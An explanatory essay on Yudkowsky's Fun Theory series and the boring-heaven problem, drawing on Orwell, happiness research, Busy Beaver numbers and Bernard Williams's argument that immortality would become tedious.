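# Yudkowsky's "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" and the boring-heaven problem

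## What did Yudkowsky say is wrong with the usual pictures of Heaven?

"Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun" is a short essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and human reasoning, posted on the group blog Overcoming Bias on 17 December 2008. It deals with the boring-heaven problem, the worry that any perfect and endless existence would become tedious. The essay opened a series on what Yudkowsky called Fun Theory, the study of what would keep a very long life, or a much better world, worth living in. The series ran until late January 2009. He published a guide to the posts on 25 January and a digest, *31 Laws of Fun*, the next day.

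The familiar cartoon version of Heaven has clouds, harps, choirs and golden streets. Yudkowsky's digest mentions the hymns and the gold but not harps. Many believers picture something livelier. "Dynamic" views, on which the blessed go on developing for ever, are currently popular, according to *In Defence of Inactivity*, a paper on boredom and rest in heaven. Yudkowsky still criticized the popular image because he thought the mistakes behind it turn up wherever people try to describe a perfect world, religious or not.

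### The objection he had in mind

Yudkowsky came to the question through transhumanism, the movement that wants to use technology to lengthen human life and extend human abilities. Its critics often ask what people would do with all that time. In his guide to the series, excerpted in LessWrong's *Fun Theory*, he complained that conservatives routinely treat endless boredom as a decisive argument against research on longer lifespans, against cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later) and occasionally against the whole Enlightenment hope of a better future. He also complained that people who raise the question tend to leave it unanswered, as though asking it were enough.

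The objection is easy to find in print. Erler's *Is there any point in worrying about the tedium of immortality?* cites John Walsh, writing in the British newspaper The Independent, as one of several authors who have told readers that they would not want to live for ever. The bioethicist Nigel Cameron gave a fuller version in Gizmodo's *Would it be boring if we could live forever?* He argues that the prospect of death spurs people to act and to engage with life, so a very long life without it would leave them listless and with little purpose.

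Critics of long lives and people who mock Heaven have much the same picture in mind, a place of permanent rest with no problems left to solve. Yudkowsky thought that if such a place would be dull, this shows only that people have imagined it badly, not that perfect and endless lives are dull and that nobody should want one. He thought it foolish to turn down a long future because of a badly imagined one.

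Yudkowsky (2002) had raised the problem some years earlier in *Singularity Fun Theory*, a web page dated 25 January of that year. He asked whether eternal life would be boring, whether we would ever run out of fun, and whether a mind would have to disable its capacity for boredom to get through eternity, like the character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* who rewires himself to enjoy carving table legs for a thousand years. The "Singularity" of the title is the arrival of minds far more intelligent than human ones.

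In 2002, Yudkowsky argued that one inexhaustible kind of fun would be enough to answer the worry about boredom, and he proposed solving complex, unfamiliar problems. Each problem should break down into smaller problems, and those into smaller ones still. The solver should feel tension as each partial solution comes near and pleasure on reaching it, not just one burst of pleasure at the end. Yudkowsky contrasted this with switching on the brain's pleasure centre directly, which he ranked among the least enlightened things a future person could do.

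Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had no mathematical version of the theory. He called the discussion "rather shaky" because it assumed that some part of the human mind would last indefinitely. He also granted that a passion for solving puzzles is arbitrary when viewed from a high enough level, but he thought it no more arbitrary than a taste for fatty food, and much less repetitive.

The 2002 page is about whether fun could last. The 2008 essay starts with an earlier question, which is why people describe such unappealing paradises. Yudkowsky also changed his mind about fiction. In 2002 he told authors that they could not write stories of daily life after the Singularity that present-day readers would find fun, because human emotions fit a hostile universe. By January 2009 he was addressing his digest to people who wanted to write such stories.

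Yudkowsky worked mainly, then and later, on what researchers now call aligned AI, meaning AI whose aims match what people value, so that the future it brings about is good by their standards. Anyone who hopes to build such an AI needs some idea of what a good future contains. Yudkowsky wanted Fun Theory for that purpose, for morale, and to answer theologians who try to justify God's permitting evil.

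### Good news and ordinary days

Yudkowsky begins by arguing that when people try to picture a perfect world, they tend to picture the moment of hearing about it. Somebody tells them "You don't have to work anymore!" and they feel a rush of relief. He objects that this rush lasts only a moment, while life there would consist of ordinary days. To judge the place fairly, he argues, people should imagine a typical moment of daily life ten years later.

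In *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky makes the point with a tired, poverty-stricken peasant who hears that in Heaven nobody will ever work again and the streets are paved with gold. On the first day this is wonderful news, because the peasant can sleep and is walking on more gold than any lord ever owned. Two months later, Yudkowsky writes, it might not be so much fun. Sleep cures exhaustion within days or weeks, and after that the peasant has no exhaustion left to relieve. Gold was exciting because it was scarce and could buy things, but in Heaven it is used to pave roads. The peasant still has whole days to fill, and the good news didn't include anything to do in them.

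The example works because promises of paradise are often promises to take something away, such as toil, hunger or fear, and their appeal depends on the listener still having it. In the next post of the series, *High Challenge*, Yudkowsky makes the same point about eternal laziness, which sounds like good news to someone who still has to work. The peasant is surely better off without toil, but the usual pictures of Heaven describe only what is taken away and leave out what would replace it.

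When people do include activities in a paradise, they choose things they believe they ought to enjoy. Yudkowsky's example is singing hymns, which does not sound like endless fun. But the devout are supposed to enjoy praying, so nobody in the congregation can say so. This helps explain how an unattractive picture of Heaven could survive for centuries. People usually correct a bad idea of fun by trying it and complaining, but nobody can try Heaven and report back, and complaining before death would sound like admitting weak faith. Secular planners could make the same mistake if they give their citizens the improving pastimes that the planners admire.

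Some people sincerely love singing hymns. Yudkowsky's warning would not apply to them unless they also assumed they would still love it with nothing else to do. He is warning that people can approve of an activity without enjoying it, as when someone buys a classic novel and never reads it.

Finally, Yudkowsky holds that human values do not come from a supernatural source. If they did, that source might have made hymns the highest good, and a soul bored by them would be wrong. Without such a source, people can reasonably work out for themselves what they want, and no outside authority forbids the future to be fun. If someone honestly expects to be bored in Heaven, that counts as evidence about Heaven, though a preacher might have treated it as a fault in the person.

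Religious readers will reject that premise, and Yudkowsky had held it for less time than his confident tone suggests. In 2002 he allowed that there might be an objective morality and said that, if there was, the whole concept of fun might miss the real problem. His observations about good news and dutiful pleasures do not depend on the premise, so a believer can accept both and conclude that preachers have described Heaven poorly.

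The rest of the series covers what a better description should include, but its general direction was clear early on. LessWrong, the community site that Yudkowsky co-founded and that now hosts the posts, describes this direction in terms of eudaimonia, the Greek philosophers' word for a life that goes well as a whole, not just one that feels pleasant. Many things contribute to such a life, including love, learning, company and challenge. The golden-streets Heaven offers comfort and splendour but leaves out most of the other things that make a life go well.

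Yudkowsky later suspected himself of the peasant's mistake. In *Eutopia is Scary* (January 2009), he described trying to invent a better world for a story, where he would be shocked and out of place, much as Benjamin Franklin would be in the present. He included ideas that offended him. In one, textbooks were gone and talking about science in public was rude, for the same reason as giving away the end of a film. To his surprise, he found this world more attractive than his earlier proposals, which had been voluntary and safe, with "clearly lighted exit signs". He began to wonder whether he had designed the safe version as good news for people in constant danger of death, and whether it would suit the everyday life of anyone less frightened.

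*Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong post of November 2025, extends the suspicion to the whole community around Yudkowsky. It compares LessWrong's readers, who dream of an unhurried future because they are in a hurry to defeat death, to medieval peasants, who imagined Heaven as rest because they toiled without stopping. The comparison seems fair, and it makes the advice to imagine an ordinary day harder to follow than it looks, because people always lack something in particular and will imagine paradise as having it.

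### What Orwell had already said

George Orwell said much of this earlier, in his 1943 essay "Why Socialists Don't Believe in Fun". He called it a commonplace that the Christian Heaven, "as usually portrayed, would attract nobody". He wrote that Christian writers either admit they cannot describe Heaven or fall back on gold, precious stones and endless hymns. Yudkowsky's digest also uses the examples of golden streets and hymns, and he credits Orwell by name in several of the posts.

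Orwell found the same lifelessness in books with no religious purpose. Jonathan Swift presented the Houyhnhnms, the rational horses in *Gulliver's Travels*, as free of human failings, but Orwell thought them "remarkably dreary creatures". They do not quarrel, they choose their mates on eugenic principles, they avoid strong affection, and they seem rather glad to die. Like the people of other utopias, they are "chiefly concerned with avoiding fuss". He wrote that the inhabitants of perfect worlds have "no spontaneous gaiety" and are usually somewhat repulsive as well.

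Orwell's explanation is similar to Yudkowsky's peasant example. He thought the makers of utopias were like a man with toothache who believes that happiness consists in not having toothache. They try to make a relief last for ever when it was precious only because it was temporary. The central observation is therefore not original to Yudkowsky.

Yudkowsky turned Orwell's diagnosis into a test anyone can apply to a proposed paradise: pick a day well after the arrival and ask what happens between breakfast and bedtime. He also added the point about dutiful pleasures, which explains why people inside a tradition fail to notice the dullness that outsiders see at once. Orwell advised socialists to stop describing perfect futures and to say they were working for human brotherhood, with happiness as a possible by-product, but Yudkowsky thought somebody had to describe the future properly, since people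 will not work for one they cannot imagine wanting to live in.

### Do people really misjudge what will make them happy?

Yudkowsky's peasant is invented, and the two laws that condense the essay cite no experiments. But the claim about good news is psychological, and psychologists have studied it as part of affective forecasting, which is predicting how happy or unhappy a future event will make you. In a long review, Wilson and Gilbert (2003) remarked that research on prediction had until recently dealt almost entirely with outside events and people's own behaviour. It had neglected people's ability to forecast their own feelings, which Wilson and Gilbert thought was what people really want to know about.

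In a 1998 study relevant to Yudkowsky's complaint, Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade asked 2,000 undergraduates in California and the Midwest to rate their satisfaction with life, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Vs. Experience* recounts. Both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied, but the ratings did not differ. The usual explanation is that a question about California makes people think of the weather, which counts for more in their guess than it does in everyday life there. Golden streets would mislead the peasant in the same way. The study did not follow anyone through a change of circumstances, but it does show people giving too much weight to the one difference they have in mind.

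The best-known evidence on what happens after a real windfall is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 1978), which compared 22 winners of large lottery prizes with 22 controls and with 29 people paralysed in accidents. The researchers expected two processes to cancel the joy of winning. Contrast would make ordinary pleasures look small beside the memory of the win, and habituation would make the new pleasures that money buys fade with repetition. As expected, the winners were no happier than the controls. They also took significantly less pleasure in a list of everyday events, which according to The New Republic's *Winning the Lottery or A Car Accident* included talking with a friend and eating breakfast.

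The Australian broadcaster SBS reports some of the average scores, out of five. For everyday pleasures, the winners scored 3.33 and the accident victims 3.48. For present happiness, the winners scored 4 and the victims 2.96.

The study's scores do not support the claim, often made in popular accounts of it, that people get used to anything, good or bad, and drift back to their original level of happiness. A gap of more than a point in present happiness is large on a five-point scale, and the Association for Psychological Science notes that readers overlooked how much less happy the injured people were than the controls. The groups were also small, and the researchers had no ratings from before the win or the accident, only what people remembered, so they could not measure how far anybody had fallen or recovered.

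Later researchers had better data and found lasting effects. The psychologist Richard Lucas used surveys that followed the same people over years, and in a 2007 paper he reported lasting drops in satisfaction after the onset of a disability. People who divorce also do not, on average, return to their earlier level. A review in American Psychologist, quoted in Econlib (2010), concluded that a person's usual level of well-being can change under some conditions and that individuals differ in how far they adapt. It also reported that people with spinal cord injuries were less happy, with a moderate to large difference.

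The effects of good fortune can also last. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) surveyed a large sample of Swedish lottery players between five and 22 years after a major draw. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable players, and the difference showed no sign of fading after more than a decade. The effects on happiness and mental health were much smaller. On this evidence, the peasant might be glad for years to have escaped poverty and still find daily life boring.

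Lucas's work also covers people who lose their jobs. They do not fully recover their former satisfaction, even after finding new work. This gives some reason to doubt the appeal of a paradise whose main attraction is that nobody has anything to do. It does not prove that people need toil, because the unemployed lose income and standing along with their occupation.

So the strong version of the psychological premise, on which every gain wears off, is false. This helps Yudkowsky, because if people always returned to the same level of happiness whatever happened to them, a well-designed future would make them no happier than a badly designed one, and Fun Theory would have nothing to study. His argument needs only the weaker claim that people judge a future by whatever stands out when they first hear of it, and that this is a poor guide to how they will feel on an ordinary day there. The Californian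 study supports this claim, and nothing in the work on disability or lotteries counts against it. Yudkowsky said only that Heaven might have become dull after two months, but the Swedish lottery winners suggest that some satisfactions last far longer.

The same evidence should make critics of long life less confident. A columnist who says eternity would be dull is also predicting a feeling from an imagined scene, while focusing on the scene's length and ignoring the rest. Yudkowsky makes a similar prediction when he says that hymns do not sound like endless fun. Either prediction could be right, but neither has been tested over anything close to the relevant span. The Swedish survey reached people at most 22 years after their win.

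## Could someone who lives forever run out of new things to learn and do?

In *Complex Novelty*, posted on 20 December 2008, three days after the essay on Heaven, Yudkowsky tried to work out how much there is to do and whether anyone could run out. He reasoned from the way learning works, because nobody can test a prediction about the thousandth century of someone's life.

### Peer's table legs

The post opens with a passage from Greg Egan's *Permutation City* about Peer, the table-leg carver Yudkowsky had mentioned in 2002. Peer lives on as software. He has finished 162,329 legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000. Just before this, he was absorbed in higher mathematics and proved new results in group theory, the algebra of symmetry. Earlier he wrote more than three hundred comic operas, and before that he studied the brain for 67 years, until he was satisfied that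 he understood consciousness.

Yudkowsky called the passage "utterly horrifying", though the novel was his favourite of Egan's early books. He thought that Peer, who had rewired himself to enjoy carving table legs, might as well have chosen noughts and crosses. His main complaint was that Peer learned nothing from the latest leg that he had not learned from the previous 162,328, and he wrote that a mind that changes so little "is scarcely experiencing time".

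Yudkowsky also took the passage to mean that Peer had run out of better things to do and had only table legs left to make. A reader objected in the comments that Egan's story doesn't show this. Peer's "exoself", an outer program that manages his mind, gives him a new vocation at random intervals, and the table legs happened to follow several harder pursuits. The reader seems to be right, since the passage Yudkowsky quotes mentions the random intervals. Peer is an example of somebody content with repetition, but his story is no evidence that a person could run out of things to do, so Yudkowsky's general argument can't rely on it.

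### Why learning uses up fun

Yudkowsky asks his readers to imagine someone who has never seen a Rubik's Cube or anything like it. Solving the first one is long and difficult, and it teaches ideas that apply far beyond the toy. The solver discovers "operators", sequences of moves that swap a few pieces and leave nearly all the others in place. The solver may also discover parity, an odd-or-even property which shows that legal moves can never reach some arrangements. Yudkowsky learned these ideas from a Cube himself. He worked on it for months, then followed the solution in a library book and found that somebody had taken his Cube apart and put it back together in an unsolvable position.

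Someone who has solved one Rubik's Cube may still find a second scrambled Cube hard enough to enjoy, but the big ideas are no longer new. In Yudkowsky's words, "you can't have the same stroke of genius twice". They would probably learn less from a larger Cube, or even a four-dimensional one, than they did from the first. An insight is valuable because it makes many later problems easier, but this also leaves less to learn from those problems.

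This seems to mean that clever people would get bored sooner, because the faster someone learns, the sooner they see that two problems are really the same. Chimpanzees can spend a lifetime on things that would quickly bore a human. By this reasoning, Peer should make himself stupid enough to find every table leg a new challenge.

Yudkowsky uses the name Fun Space for the activities that are neither trivial nor impossible for a given mind and still have something to teach it. Rubik's Cube, he argues, is outside a chimpanzee's Fun Space because a chimpanzee cannot understand it at all. As a mind learns, some problems become too easy and drop out, while others that used to be hopeless become merely very hard. Someone who has solved the Cube, for example, will find it easier to invent group theory. Yudkowsky thought that humans have a larger Fun Space than chimpanzees, by much more than the difference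 in brain size, but he offered this only as an impression.

Yudkowsky concluded that minds should grow. Practice and knowledge open up new problems, but he thought some insights need a larger or better-designed brain. He read Egan as disagreeing, and as believing that humans can understand anything that is understandable. A growing mind could also fit its accumulated experience together, while a fixed one might end up with a heap of unrelated memories. Yudkowsky was bothered that people would have to move on from each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of what it offered, and he compared himself to a player who hates to leave a level of a computer game with any monster still alive. Growth also raises the question of whether the resulting mind is still the same person.

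### How large is Fun Space?

A mind of N bits (yes-or-no units of information) can represent about 2^N problems, so the number grows exponentially with the size of the mind. Most of these problems are trivial, hopeless or too similar to others to be fun. Yudkowsky argued that even if the number of fun ones grew only as N squared, which he called a "ridiculously tiny rate", there would still be more than anyone could handle.

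Whether that is true depends on N. If N is 1,000, N squared gives a million fun problems, and someone who solved one a day would finish them in about 2,700 years. If N is 10^14, close to common estimates of the number of connections in a human brain, there are 10^28 problems. At one a second, they would last about 3 × 10^20 years, more than 20 billion times the age of the universe. Both cases are invented, since nobody knows how Fun Space really grows or what the right N is for a person. They suggest that Yudkowsky's claim holds for something as large as a human brain, provided the N-squared guess isn't far too high.

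Both totals are finite, however, so neither would last forever. A mind with N bits has at most 2^N different states, so after enough changes it must return to a state it has been in before. A literally endless life that never repeats itself therefore needs a mind that keeps growing without limit.

The repetition wouldn't necessarily be boring, because a mind in exactly the same state as before has the same memories, and so cannot remember having done all this already. One of Yudkowsky's readers said that if Fun Space ever ran out, he would happily delete some memories and live through a simulated twenty-first century as though for the first time. The tedium that critics of long life have in mind would arrive far earlier, while a person still remembers the last thousand similar problems.

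### Could life keep getting better?

New things to do are not necessarily better ones. In *Continuous Improvement*, posted on 11 January 2009, Yudkowsky asked whether a life could keep improving fast enough that the person never got used to it. He started from the finding that people adapt to good fortune, and supposed they might need each year to be better than the last by some fixed percentage.

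Growth at a fixed percentage compounds quickly. In a first calculation that was partly a joke, Yudkowsky estimated how intense a pleasure could become before the brain chemicals behind it collapsed into a black hole, and found that pleasure growing 10% a year would reach that limit in under 1,200 years. Storing pleasure as an ordinary 64-bit computer number would extend that to about 7,500 years. But he doubted that writing down a bigger number makes anybody happier, and he admitted that he did not know what would.

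In his more serious calculation, Yudkowsky assumes that the amount of fun a mind can have grows as the cube of its size. Someone who wants 2% more fun every year must then become ten times larger about every 350 years. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so the growth has to stop after 80 such steps, or about 28,000 years. This is far shorter than the 3 × 10^20 years in the illustration above because it requires life to keep improving at a compound rate, not just that there is always something new to learn.

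People who could manage with a fixed amount of improvement each year would do much better. Yudkowsky thought that minds growing at this steady rate could last until the end of the universe in many cosmological models, and could even have children. He accepted that, for several reasons, physics as now understood rules out living literally forever, but he hoped that physics was incomplete in a way that would allow it.

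The 28,000-year limit depends largely on whether people need each year's improvement to be a percentage of what they already have. Yudkowsky mentioned that the senses work roughly this way, since people notice a change only if it is a certain fraction of what was there before. But noticing a change is different from being glad of one's situation. Swedish lottery winners stayed more satisfied after a single improvement, which counts against the idea that people need a raise every year. The limit seems to show the consequence of one very demanding standard rather than when life would go stale.

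### The Busy Beaver analogy

Growth is useful only if there is always more to understand. If there are only so many ideas as deep as parity, a mind that had learned them all would find nothing new except the answers to problems like multiplying large numbers. Yudkowsky thought it unjustified to declare that the known deep ideas are the only ones, and he used a puzzle from the theory of computation to suggest that deep ideas might never run out.

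A Turing machine is a simple imaginary computer that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a short table of rules. The number of "states" in the table measures the size of the program. If the machine starts on a blank tape, it may eventually halt or run forever. The Busy Beaver number for a given size is the number of steps in the longest run that halts. For one to four states, the numbers are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

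No single program can compute all the Busy Beaver numbers. Such a program would let us tell whether any machine halts, because a machine still running after the Busy Beaver number of steps for its size will never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide which machines halt. Yudkowsky inferred that larger machines must keep behaving in ways that nobody could have learned from smaller ones. A mind with infinite time to watch them would have something like an endless series of deep insights, none of which follows from those before it.

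He called this "not conclusive" but "at least suggestive". He was wary of debaters who borrow from Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of proof, and said such results support inexhaustible insight only by loose analogy. He also granted that a reader might not want to spend eternity on the odd behaviour of slightly larger Turing machines. Another gap in the argument is that Turing's result shows no one method will ever be enough, but the extra methods might be ugly and specialised rather than deep.

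In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that the fifth Busy Beaver number was believed to be 47,176,870. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, the first new value proved in over 40 years. Their proof determines whether each of 181,385,789 five-state machines halts, and they wrote it in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. An online collaboration did the work, so at least some people find studying unusual Turing machines worthwhile. But the proof cannot have needed a new deep idea for each of the 181 million machines.

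The sixth Busy Beaver number gives Yudkowsky more support. In 2008 the best known lower bound had 2,880 digits. The current record, which a researcher known as mxdys found in June 2025, is more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. 10↑↑8 means a tower of eight tens, each the exponent of the one below. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, and the value of the second is the height of a third. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) describes such numbers as physically impossible to write out in standard notation.

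The size of the number matters less here than Antihydra, a six-state machine that researchers discovered in June 2024. The sixth value is still unknown, and according to BusyBeaverWiki, nobody can determine it without solving a problem like the Collatz conjecture. Under that conjecture, every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Adding one state introduced a different kind of difficulty, as Yudkowsky's analogy would suggest, but that doesn't show that every later step will do the same.

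### Is insight the same as fun?

Several of Yudkowsky's readers thought he had shown, at most, that there is plenty to learn. One accused him of equivocating between insight and fun, because insights may be fun without being the same thing as fun. This reader pointed out that becoming a world champion runner takes relatively little insight. A game designer in the same discussion was closer to Yudkowsky's view, saying that fun in games comes from learning new skills.

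Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to define Fun Space exactly, and they allowed for both kinds of enjoyment. In their definition, a piece of information is fun for a mind if the mind can turn it into knowledge and either has never done so before ("novelty fun") or enjoys the activity itself however often it repeats it ("process fun"). A biologist who finds a new species of beetle by her usual methods has novelty fun, while someone who goes back to the museum to look at the same painting has process fun.

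They then imagined an endless table with a row for every possible mind and a column for every piece of information. A mind has an infinite Fun Space if its row contains infinitely many entries marked "true". Ziesche and Yampolskiy could not prove that any human has an infinite Fun Space, and thought it almost certain that some do not. Their definition is flawed because it counts everything new and within reach as fun, although they say that plenty of new things are boring. But the distinction between the two kinds of fun is useful.

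People who enjoy process fun need less novelty. Someone who loves running, or looking at one painting, doesn't need a new lesson each time, so fun problems have to fill only part of an endless life. This supports Yudkowsky's conclusion that people need not run out of things to do, but it weakens his case against Peer, who carves table legs purely as process fun. One reader defended Peer by saying that carving satisfies him completely and that there is nothing wrong with it. Another described a mathematics professor who had made a great many bows and still enjoyed it, though the professor also has mathematics, while Peer has given up everything except table legs.

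Another objection concerns puzzles that people invent to keep themselves busy. One reader could not see how the nth arbitrary mathematical problem was any better than the nth table leg. A new problem may teach something that another identical leg will not, but possibly neither matters to anybody, and more novelty does not change that. Yudkowsky said that Peer was making more than one mistake and that *Complex Novelty* dealt with only one of them.

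The same reader made the stronger point that if people could copy insights from one brain to another, each discovery would be new only once, and anyone who worked it out again would be pretending to discover it. The whole population would then have to divide Fun Space among themselves. In the larger illustration above, eight billion people who each solved a different problem every second would finish all 10^28 in about 40 billion years. That is still around three times the age of the universe, but it is far less time than before, and it shrinks with every person added. People could keep more discoveries for themselves by choosing not to copy insights, as they now avoid hearing how a film ends.

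### When is repetition boring?

If every activity with nothing new to learn were boring, people would be bored with breathing. Yudkowsky addressed this problem in *In Praise of Boredom*, posted on 18 January 2009. According to a summary shared by MinibearRex (2013), in *[SEQ RERUN] In Praise of Boredom*, the post starts from the idea that people do not want to tire of breathing or thinking, but do want to tire of playing the same level of a video game over and over, and would not count it as a new game if the pixels changed shade.

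Yudkowsky argued that repetition is harmless at two levels. The lowest level includes processes like breathing and cell division, which have so few variations that nobody could avoid repeating them, and which make more interesting activities possible. The highest level includes activities like thinking, or changing one's beliefs to fit the evidence. These stay the same for a lifetime, but they allow an immense variety of particular thoughts and are part of who a person is. He thought people need novelty at the levels in between.

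He illustrated the upper level with a chess computer that has become conscious. Every game seems different to it until it can see its own workings and finds the same few routines running for every move. Yudkowsky admitted a small fear that understanding intelligence completely would have the same effect on him. He did not expect this to happen, since he already knew in outline how learning works and still enjoyed learning. A reader of *Complex Novelty* suggested that all problems ultimately belong to one class, "problems", so the 162,329th would be as dull as the table leg. The same answer applies here, because solving problems is a high-level activity that people can do forever without doing the same thing twice.

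The economist Robin Hanson suggested that this was only Yudkowsky's idea of boredom, not the human one. He wrote in a comment that many people seem happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, collecting money, status and sex. When they do want something new, such as a car, they want it for status and don't expect to learn from it. Someone replied by asking whether such people also eat the same food every day and watch the same film every time they go to the cinema, and suggested that any life looks repetitive from a distance.

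That reply is fair, but a defender of Peer can use it too, because every piece of wood has a different grain. Whether someone is repeating themselves depends on how finely one describes what they do. Yudkowsky's best response is to ask whether the person can learn anything from the differences. A beginner may learn something from a knot in the wood, but a carver on leg 162,329 hardly will. Hanson's observation still describes the way many people live. Yudkowsky conceded that human boredom probably does not work exactly as he described, and said he was mainly concerned with how it ought to work in the long run.

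Experiments give some support to the link between boredom and learning. For a Princeton doctoral thesis, *Information Sampling, Learning and Exploration*, Geana (2015) had people guess the next number, from 0 to 100, that a machine on a screen would produce. In some games the numbers clustered around an average that players could learn. In others the numbers were completely random, and in a third type of game the screen showed the answer before the player guessed. Players earned more points for closer guesses and rated their boredom as they played.

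Average boredom was about 80 when the answer was on the screen, 63 when the numbers were random and 41 when there was a pattern to learn. Boredom in the random games started at about the same level as in the learnable ones and ended close to the level in the games that showed the answer, as players gradually realised there was nothing to learn. Success alone did not keep people interested, since a perfect score was easiest in the most boring games.

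In a second experiment, Geana let players leave a game whenever they liked and start another. They stayed longest in games where they could learn something. They left the games with visible answers early, although these paid best, and so gave up about a dollar or two. In a pilot study, people offered as much as $40 for a monotonous task, about three times the usual payment, still quit much earlier than was in their financial interest.

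These results fit Yudkowsky's claim that an activity goes stale when people stop learning from it. They also fit his claim that learning uses up fun, because boredom rose over the session in every kind of game, including the learnable ones. Geana suggested that the task as a whole was losing its novelty, though tiredness could also explain the rise. But guessing numbers for points for an hour is very different from having a hobby, and even more different from living a whole life. Unlike the bow-making professor, nobody in the experiment had chosen the activity because they loved it.

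In Geana's third experiment, boredom also depended on what else was available. Forty students played the same gambling game for twenty minutes, knowing that afterwards they would either watch an interesting video or count the words in an article on mathematical typography. Those expecting the video found the game more boring. If that holds outside the laboratory, a larger Fun Space would make people less patient with any one part of it, and Peer may be content partly because his exoself keeps his mind off everything except table legs.

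## Would an endless life stay worth living for the person living it?

A person could have an endless supply of things to learn and still not want to do anything. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that anyone who lived long enough would end up in that position, unless they changed so much that the later life would hardly be theirs. Most later philosophers of immortality have set out to answer or defend his essay.

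### Elina Makropulos

Williams took his example from a 1922 play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Elina Makropulos, born on Crete in 1585, is the daughter of the Emperor Rudolf II's physician. Her father mixes a potion that gives 300 years of youth, and the Emperor makes him try it on her first. When the play opens, she is a famous opera singer who has lived under many names, and she wants the formula back because the potion's effect is nearly over. She sings perfectly, but hardly anything interests her. When a young man kills himself for love of her, she asks whether she has to tear her hair out every time someone dies. In the end she gives the formula away, and a younger singer burns it.

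In Williams's version, Elina has been 42 for three centuries, and everything that could "make sense to one particular human being of 42" has already happened to her. He calls her trouble boredom, though it is more serious than that word suggests. In *When Death Comes Too Late*, Hauskeller (2021) describes Williams's worry that people would reach a stage where they become indifferent to the world and to themselves, and would have done better to die sooner. Čapek's Elina is less sure that an earlier death would have been better. She came looking for another 300 years, and she admits she fears death even while describing her apathy.

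Williams explained Elina's condition by distinguishing two kinds of desire. People want water and oxygen because they need them to stay alive, so these desires presuppose that life will go on and give no reason why it should. Wanting to see one's children grow up, or to finish a novel, does give a reason. Williams called desires like these categorical, and thought she had none left.

Pereira and Timmerman (2020), in *The (un)desirability of immortality*, set out the argument. Given enough time, a person will either satisfy each categorical desire or lose interest in it. For example, a parent's children leave home, and a novelist finishes the book or gives it up. After that, the person either has nothing to live for and becomes intolerably bored, or develops new desires. Williams thought new desires would not help if they came with a new character. He required that it should "clearly be me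 who lives forever", and that the life ahead should be one the person could hope for, given their present aims.

A case from the philosopher Jeff McMahan makes the second requirement more plausible. In it, you are twenty and have an illness that will kill you within five years. A cure would give you about sixty more happy years, but it would also change your personality. You would hate the sports you now like, lose touch with your closest friends and work on projects that seem bizarre to you today. Pereira and Timmerman expect most people to hesitate or refuse. Hesitating is probably right, but it shows only that losing one's character is a serious loss, and someone could feel that loss and still take the cure.

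### Would a growing mind still be you?

Yudkowsky's proposal that minds should keep growing is a good answer to the threat of boredom, but it works by changing the person, and Williams's second requirement was about such changes. On Yudkowsky's 2% schedule, a mind would be about seven times its original size after three centuries and ten billion times after 3,500 years. Someone alive today might be glad that such a mind will exist, but it is harder to say why they should look forward to its pleasures as their own when they could not understand them.

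An obvious reply is that these changes would happen slowly. Sophie-Grace Chappell points out that a person's projects do not all end at once. They overlap like the threads in a rope, so a chain of shared concerns connects a person at thirty to the same person at a thousand, even if they have no project in common at those two ages. Marya Schechtman answers that people can lose their identity "slowly as well as quickly". Pereira and Timmerman ask readers to imagine gradually becoming a political extremist, or someone obsessed with golf. Spreading such a change over centuries would not make it reassuring.

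David Benatar has a better reply to Williams. Small children have almost none of the categorical desires they will have as adults. In their survey, Pereira and Timmerman say that one of them, as a child, wanted to be a professional footballer and had no idea what a philosopher was. If people had no reason to live on into a life they cannot yet relate to, that child would have had no reason to grow up, which is absurd. A defender of Williams could say that the child may reasonably go on living but does not have to. Pereira and Timmerman find this hard to believe, and they add that it would let an adult reasonably choose immortality too.

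Benatar's example of children growing up seems to refute the claim that a great change of character removes every reason to go on, but it doesn't show that every great change is good. People are glad that children grow up because they can judge adult life and see that it is good, whereas nobody can judge the life of a mind ten billion times larger.

In his digest, *31 Laws of Fun*, Yudkowsky warns against getting smarter so fast that people cannot absorb their new intelligence. He also wanted a life to form a connected story with long-term consequences, not a series of separate episodes. These rules would protect people from changing so suddenly that they no longer recognized themselves, and if people also chose each step, nobody could force a new character on them. But the person who approves the hundredth step has already been through ninety-nine others, and may approve of things that would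 have appalled the person who began. Choice can therefore guarantee that somebody always wants the next century without guaranteeing that the person deciding today would want the tenth.

### Pleasures that bear repeating

The American philosopher John Martin Fischer thinks people can avoid boredom without changing very much. People want some pleasures only once or a few times, such as climbing Everest or solving a particular mathematical problem. Other pleasures are repeatable, and Fischer's examples of these include Bach's Second Partita for unaccompanied violin and the fog in Golden Gate Park. He agrees that anyone would tire of them if they came too close together, but thinks a person who spaced them out and mixed them with other things could enjoy them forever. Ziesche and Yampolskiy would call this process fun.

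In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) also dispute that immortality must be boring. They argue that some projects have no end, such as reading every novel, because people keep writing new ones. They think it absurd to suppose that after a certain number of close friendships, another would add nothing to a person's life.

Shelly Kagan doubts that a supply of new examples is enough. He imagines someone who has seen billions of great works of art and got everything they could from them. There is always more art to see, but none of it can engage this person afresh. Elina has the same problem with men. She has fallen in love many times, and telling her that she has never been with a rich, charming Australian would not help.

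Other critics think Fischer has not grasped how long forever is. Brian Ribeiro says that after a billion years of some pleasure, there would still be just as much of eternity left, and that no earthly enjoyment could survive repetition on that scale. In a novel by Julian Barnes, people in heaven get whatever they want, and after thousands of years they all ask to die. The narrator never tires of his breakfast, but he does not find that reason enough to stay.

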